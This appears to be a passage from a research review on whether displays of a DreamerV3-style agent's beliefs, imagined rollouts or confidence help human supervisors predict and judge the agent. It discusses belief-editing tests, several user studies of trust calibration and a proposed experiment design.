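None of these experiments tests whether a Dreamer-style agent acts on a human-readable belief after researchers change it. Roy and colleagues ran such a test on agents trained with Causal Self-Talk, but those agents had no world model. The duck-finding task they used would also suit DreamerV3.

Suppose again that DreamerV3 has seen the "dax" in the red room and the "gavagai" in the blue room, and that a probe correctly gives a probability of 0.925 that the dax is still in the red room when the next trial starts. The instruction is "Collect a dax." The researchers edit the latent state just enough that the probe's output shows the two ducks in swapped places, and then let the agent walk. The agent should go to the blue room if its policy uses the displayed belief, and to the red room as before if it doesn't.

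The edit must change only the information that the probe reads. Copying in the whole latent state from an episode where the ducks really were the other way round would be less informative. The policy has no other input, so its behaviour would almost have to change, whichever part of the state it was using.

The researchers would also have to check that they had changed the belief and not just the probe's output. They could generate 1,000 rollouts in which the agent enters the blue room and count how many include the dax. If the edit worked, about 925 should. A random edit of the same size should not send the agent to the blue room. An edit that swaps the "kleeg" and the "plork" should not send it there either, because the agent isn't looking for them.

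The walk takes many steps, and the agent receives a new image at each one. An edit to $z$ alone would last through the walk only if it entered $h$ at the next update and persisted there, so the researchers should test edits to $h$ as well. When the agent reaches the blue room and sees the gavagai, it should drop the false belief and look for the dax elsewhere. If it kept looking in the blue room, that would suggest the edit had damaged its ability to learn from what it sees.

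The Tiger task would allow a finer test because the correct action depends on the exact probability. With one action left, the researchers could lower the displayed belief in small steps from 0.97 to 0.50 and record the probability at which the agent switches from opening the right-hand door to listening. The best policy switches at 0.90. An agent that switched at 0.70 would still be acting on the displayed belief, but a supervisor would need to know that it takes more risks than it should. If the agent kept opening the door all the way down to 0.50 while its rollouts followed the edits, the displayed belief would be affecting the world model's predictions but not the policy's choice of action.

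## Whether people judge agents better when shown what the agent expects

A supervisor must notice a displayed belief and read it correctly for it to be useful, even if it is accurate and drives the agent's actions. Testing whether a display helps requires showing it to some people, withholding it from others, and comparing their judgements, which very few researchers have done. The closest experiment with a Dreamer agent showed people something other than its belief, and the closest experiment with beliefs used ones that a program had calculated rather than learned.

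### Picturing the state the agent needed

When an agent does something unexpected, people often want to know why it didn't do something else. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) extended DreamerV3 to answer this question. A person names the action they wanted, and the agent's world model predicts what that action would have led to. The prediction doesn't cover what would have had to be different for the agent to choose that action.

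Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model to supply the missing part. DreamerV3's model estimates $\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of the next state given the current state and an action. The reverse model estimates $\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$, the probability of the earlier state given the action and the state that followed. It trains on the same recordings in reverse order, without the rewards. A decoder then turns its estimate into a picture.

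The method is meant for people who can't retrain an agent but can rearrange its surroundings. If the picture shows a pallet of a different colour, for example, they can change the pallet.

Bayes's rule explains how a model of the environment can reveal something about the policy:

$$\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;d(s_t)$$

Here $d(s_t)$ is how often the state occurs in the recordings, and $\pi$ is the policy that produced them. The middle factor favours states in which the agent tended to take the action. Suppose a Tiger agent has heard one growl from the left and listens again, although the person wanted it to open the right-hand door. A well-trained agent rarely opens that door until it has heard two more growls from the left than from the right, so the reverse model should generate a state that includes a second growl. The person would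 learn that the agent needed more evidence, but not that its current belief was 0.85.

The recordings also include the agent's early, clumsy attempts, so $\pi$ is an average over training rather than the finished policy. Singh and colleagues don't describe checking whether the finished policy takes the wanted action when given the pictured state. This check would catch some pictures that look plausible but are wrong.

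### Four failures in a kitchen

The study used a version of Crafter with a kitchen, where agents had to gather ingredients and make coffee. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. Singh and colleagues trained four agents, each in surroundings that never changed. They then altered one thing and filmed each agent failing or wasting time.

All 70 participants watched the films and saw four snapshots from each. With each snapshot, 37 of them also saw a picture from the reverse world model, and the other 33 did not. To name the cause of each failure, participants chose one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so a person guessing at random had a 6.25% chance of being right.

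| What had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| An object the recipe did not need was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| A necessary object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| A necessary object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was statistically significant in every scenario. People who saw the extra pictures reported a lower mental workload and took about as long per scenario as people who didn't (3.55 minutes compared with 3.68).

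### Why a photograph might have worked as well

Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents to make them fail in a simple environment for a known reason. As a result, each reverse model had seen only one kitchen, so its pictures probably looked much like that kitchen before the change. Only the people who had the pictures could compare the kitchen before and after the change. A saved image from training might have helped them just as much, without any world model. The study did not compare the pictures with a saved image or with any other kind of explanation.

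An agent trained in hundreds of kitchens would be a harder test. Its reverse model might generate a kitchen with a different floor, no cow and the stove in a different place, and the person would have to work out which difference mattered. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

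Participants also had help finding where the agent left the best path. One of the four snapshots always showed that point, and the other three came from random points. A supervisor watching an hour of driving would have to find where the agent went off the best path without help.

Participants only had to diagnose a past failure, not predict what the agent would do next or how it would behave in another kitchen. Someone who correctly answers that the stove has moved may still not know whether the agent would cope if the milk moved instead. Singh and colleagues suggest that people could use the pictures to control an agent by changing its surroundings, but they did not test this.

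The pictures also did not show what the agent believed at the time. Suppose a driving system stays behind the parked van when its supervisor wants it to pull out. A reverse world model might draw an empty road, since the system usually pulls out when the road is empty. The supervisor would see the same picture whether the system had given a hidden cyclist a probability of 0.2 or 0.9.

People who saw the pictures also reported more trust ($p \approx 0.034$), even though every agent they had watched had failed. It isn't clear what they were rating. One survey item read "I am wary of the tool", and participants may have taken "the tool" to mean the error report rather than the robot. Trusting the report more would be reasonable because it had helped them, but trusting the robot more would be harder to justify, since moving a single object was enough to make it fail. The study can't separate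 these possibilities, because participants never had to decide whether to rely on the robot and never saw it succeed.

### Telling people how sure a robot is

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), an older experiment, tested beliefs more directly. It recruited 160 people online to search a simulated town with a robot scout, and analysed data from 140 of them. Before each building, the robot checked for gunmen and dangerous chemicals and advised whether it was safe. The person then decided whether to put on protective gear. Using the gear took extra time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the beginning. Each person completed three missions of eight buildings.

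The robot was a POMDP agent whose model the researchers specified by hand, and a program updated the robot's belief with the standard formula. The experiment therefore tests the value of displaying a belief without the difficulty of training a neural network to learn it or using a probe to find it.

Some people worked with a high-ability robot that was always right, and others with a low-ability robot whose faulty camera missed gunmen, making about one in six of its recommendations wrong. The robot gave its advice alone, with its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or with the findings of its chemical sensor, camera and microphone. When the faulty camera's findings conflicted with another sensor's, the robot's belief was less certain, so its stated confidence tended to be lower when its advice was wrong.

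*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), a companion paper, includes another group, who received findings from the chemical sensor and the camera but not the microphone. These are the results for the low-ability robot. Trust is a rating of the robot's ability from 1 to 7, and the last two rows are estimates calculated from the published averages.

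| | Confidence | Three sensors | Two sensors | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 6.15 | 6.07 | 4.28 | 4.31 |
| Advice followed (compliance) | 84.6% | 81.5% | 77.0% | 74.2% |
| Correct decisions | 91.9% | 87.0% | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| Good advice followed (estimate) | 96% | 91% | 81% | 78% |
| Bad advice followed (estimate) | 28% | 34% | 59% | 57% |

Compliance is hard to interpret by itself, because following advice is right only when the advice is good. The estimates separate the two cases. Let $c$ be the share of the robot's advice that is correct, $F$ the share that people follow, and $D$ the share of their decisions that are correct. There are only two options, with gear or without, so a person who rejects bad advice always makes the correct choice. It follows that

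$$\text{good advice followed} = \frac{F + D - (1-c)}{2c}, \qquad \text{bad advice followed} = \frac{F - D + (1-c)}{2(1-c)}$$

If the robot is right 5/6 of the time ($c = 5/6$), stating its confidence raises compliance from 78% to 96% when it is right and lowers it from 57% to 28% when it is wrong. Overall compliance rose from 74.2% to 84.6%. That difference was not statistically significant, and it obscures most of the improvement because it combines the two cases.

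Someone who always followed the low-ability robot's advice would have been correct in about 83% of decisions. People who received only the advice did worse (71.9%) because they often rejected advice that was right. Those who also knew the robot's confidence did better than the robot (91.9%).

The group with two sensors gained almost nothing. A report that the camera had found no gunmen did little to help someone who suspected that the camera was broken. The microphone could settle the matter by picking up a suspicious conversation. A true report of the robot's evidence therefore helped people only if it could change their decision. A display of latent variables might fail for the same reason, even if every variable were correctly labelled.

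With the high-ability robot, explanations made no significant difference. People decided correctly 93.4% of the time with advice alone and 87.8% of the time when the robot stated its confidence. This gap may be due to chance, but some people could also have rejected correct advice because the robot stated a confidence of 67%.

### Some reasons for caution

The companion paper reveals two weaknesses in the comparison. First, Wang and colleagues initially recruited only the advice-only and two-sensor groups. They added confidence and the third sensor in a later round, after seeing that two sensors had not helped, so the later groups may have differed in other ways. Second, all 18 people they excluded for incomplete data had received explanations. If careless participants were more likely to drop out, those who remained in these groups would have looked better than a typical user.

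These problems are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because it is so large. With the low-ability robot, people completed 97.1% of missions when they knew its confidence and 52.2% when they had advice alone.

A larger limitation for learned beliefs is that the robot's confidence usually fell when the robot was wrong, so people could adopt a rule such as ignoring advice given with less than 75% confidence. A learned world model might be just as confident when wrong, or a probe might show 97% confidence when the agent's state implied 60%. The same rule would then lead people to follow bad advice, and no one in this experiment faced that situation.

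Knowing the robot's confidence also taught people little about how it worked. People who were shown the confidence number rated their understanding of the robot's decisions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for people who received advice alone, but they could not tell from the number that the camera was broken. Wang and colleagues found this concerning. They had measured understanding only by asking people whether they understood.

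### Trust and accurate reliance

Trust is well placed when people rely on an agent where it is right and hold back where it is wrong. A single trust rating can't show whether they do. People rated their trust in the low-ability robot at 6.15 when it stated its confidence, and their trust in the high-ability robot at 6.39 when it only gave advice. These ratings are nearly the same, although the low-ability robot was wrong about one time in six and the high-ability robot was never wrong.

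The higher rating for the low-ability robot may still have been reasonable, since a robot that indicates when it is uncertain is more useful than an equally accurate one that does not. But people's own success may also have influenced the rating. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed the data from this experiment and from a later one in which the robot used reinforcement learning. The robot's sensor readings and advice followed a fixed script, so people who worked with the same version had different results only because of their own choices.

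Gurney and colleagues found that people who had made more correct choices thought the robot was more benevolent, after adjusting for the version of the robot and how often people followed it. In the original experiment, each additional correct choice out of 24 went with a rating 0.126 points higher on the seven-point scale, or about one point higher for eight more correct choices. The evidence was weaker for ratings of ability. In the original data, only 78 people had completed that scale and the effect was not significant. In the later data, the effect was significant but added little to the model's fit.

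If something similar happens with displays of belief, a useful display could raise trust simply because it helps people succeed more often. Easier tasks could raise trust for the same reason.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, such as debug an agent or work with it, and use ratings only as a supplement. A later study, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), supports this point. The researchers trained agents to pursue four different goals in *Ms. Pac-Man*, including losing lives as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

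| Explanation | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting from a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the image that influenced the action | 22.5% |

People were often much too confident in their answers. When shown the description of the next action, more confident people were right less often. Ratings of how easy or understandable an explanation was did not correlate with accuracy for any of the four explanations, so Towers and colleagues could not have used those ratings to tell which explanation worked.

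The two explanations that concern the future, the expected rewards and the video, did best. The expected rewards show the agent's forecast, but they helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose lives, because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. The video was more useful, although it showed past behaviour rather than what the agent expected this time. It is therefore a good baseline for evaluating any display of imagined futures.

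### Showing people imagined futures

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (Wenninghoff, 2024), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, presents a prototype built on DreamerV3. When a user asks about an action, the prototype displays an imagined rollout as pictures. The policy chooses the actions in the rollout, which ends when the model predicts that the agent has reached its goal. Unlike a reverse world model, the prototype shows what the agent expects to happen given its present state.

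Wenninghoff planned two studies. Experts in reinforcement learning would watch an agent and judge whether it could solve its task, with and without pictures of the future it imagined. Ordinary users would then predict an agent's next actions and rate their confidence. Wenninghoff notes that such pictures might give people false confidence, but leaves that question outside the project.

The prototype had problems that could give users false confidence. Its images were small and blurred, and the imagined world did not stay the same, so an agent that walked in a circle in its imagination could return to a place that now looked different. A user judging a route through a maze might see a path to the exit that doesn't exist.

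The project later moved towards diagnosing failures. *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation* (Wenninghoff and Schwammberger, 2025) compares imagined and observed trajectories step by step to find out whether a failure came from the world model, the estimated values or the predicted rewards. Its abstract describes tests on several tasks but no study with people, and no results from the two planned studies seem to have appeared.

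Researchers have also developed other displays faster than they have tested them with users. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) trained a Dreamer agent to describe its imagined plans in words before acting. They scored each description automatically by comparing it with a description of what happened when the agent carried out the plan. The two descriptions matched closely in a fixed version of Crafter, but when they differed, Barker and Leonetti could not tell whether the world model or the translation was wrong. They did not test whether people could use the descriptions. They also rewarded new policies for reaching states whose descriptions matched a goal. Those descriptions would be a risky way to supervise those policies, for the same reasons as any read-out used in training.

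*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) includes a small exploratory study in which experts found graphs of cause and effect useful for examining an agent's strategy in a simple war game. But players can see the full state of the game, and the graphs relate quantities such as the number of soldiers on each side, so the study provides little evidence about displays of belief.

Research on driving comes closer to the setting where such displays might matter. Jansen, Colley and colleagues showed 50 people videos of real traffic twice a day for three days, with overlays of what an automated car had detected, what it predicted pedestrians would do, and how uncertain it was. They measured perceived safety, trust and mental workload. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, studied how passengers respond to more or less specific explanations when a car's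 detection is imperfect. A passenger's sense of safety doesn't measure whether the passenger could have predicted that the car would fail to brake.

### A study in which the display is sometimes wrong

To settle the question, researchers would need to combine a learned belief with a decision that people can get right or wrong. The duck-finding task DaxDucks would again be suitable, and researchers could train a DreamerV3 agent on it in the usual way.

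Each trial would begin with a video of everything the agent had seen so far, ending in the central room with the instruction "Collect a dax." The participant would also have a map of where the dax was now, which the agent might not know because the tags could have changed while it was elsewhere. The participant would predict which room the agent was about to enter, then decide whether to stop it. They would earn 1 point if the agent found the right duck, lose 3 if it touched a wrong one, and score 0 if they stopped it. Under this scoring, a person should let the agent continue only if its chance of success is above 75%.

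Researchers would assign people at random, all in the same round, to one of five groups:

- film and map only
- the same, with the probability that the agent's latent state gives to each room
- the same, with ten imagined rollouts
- the same, with a recording of the agent in a similar situation, the kind of explanation that did best in *Ms. Pac-Man*
- the same, with the exact belief that a program calculates from what the agent has seen

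The last group tests whether people need access to the agent's state. If the exact belief helped them predict the agent just as well, a supervisor could do without probes wherever someone knew the rules of the task. The exact belief should help less when the agent's learned belief differs from it. Researchers could create such cases by changing how often the tags move and not retraining the agent.

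Everyone would make one prediction after watching the film and another after seeing the display or, in the group without a display, after a second look at the film. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar comparison with language models to measure how much an explanation adds to what people could already predict. Its participants are also told to predict the model's answer rather than give the one they believe is correct. Participants here would likewise predict where the agent will go, not where it should go.

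A displayed belief can be wrong in two ways. If the agent is mistaken and the display shows its belief accurately, the person should trust the display as a record of what the agent believes, and stop the agent. If the display misreports the agent's belief, the person should ignore the display. Researchers could create the second case in, say, a fifth of trials by changing the numbers on the screen without changing the agent.

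| Where the agent is heading | What the display shows | Trials | Points per trial if the person lets it go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right room | Right room | 56 | +1 |
| Right room | Wrong room | 14 | +1 |
| Wrong room | Wrong room | 24 | −3 |
| Wrong room | Right room | 6 | −3 |

Someone who never stopped the agent would score −20 over the 100 trials. Someone who always believed the display would let the agent go in 62 trials and score 38, and someone who judged every trial perfectly would score 70. To score above 38, people would have to notice when the display conflicted with the film, such as when the agent had last seen the dax in the red room but the display put it in the blue one. Practice trials with feedback would give them a chance to learn how often the display was wrong.

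The researchers should also include an agent whose policy ignores its belief, such as one that always returns to the room where it last succeeded. If people who saw the film and an accurate display of the agent's belief predicted its behaviour less well than people who saw only the film, that would be direct evidence that a readable belief can mislead people.

People would also rate their confidence and trust, so that the researchers could compare each person's ratings with their score. The analysis should include everyone who started, to avoid the problem of uneven dropouts. If individual scores for predicting the agent's next room had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 36 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two groups. Scores on the trials with a false display would vary more because there are fewer of those trials.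 If their standard deviation were 30 points, the same test would require about 140 people per group.

The results would also indicate how reliable a display has to be. If a person always believes the display and it is wrong in a proportion $q$ of trials, they score $0.7 - 1.6q$ points per trial on average. If people with only the film and map averaged 0.3, a person who always believed the display would outscore them only if it was wrong in fewer than one trial in four.
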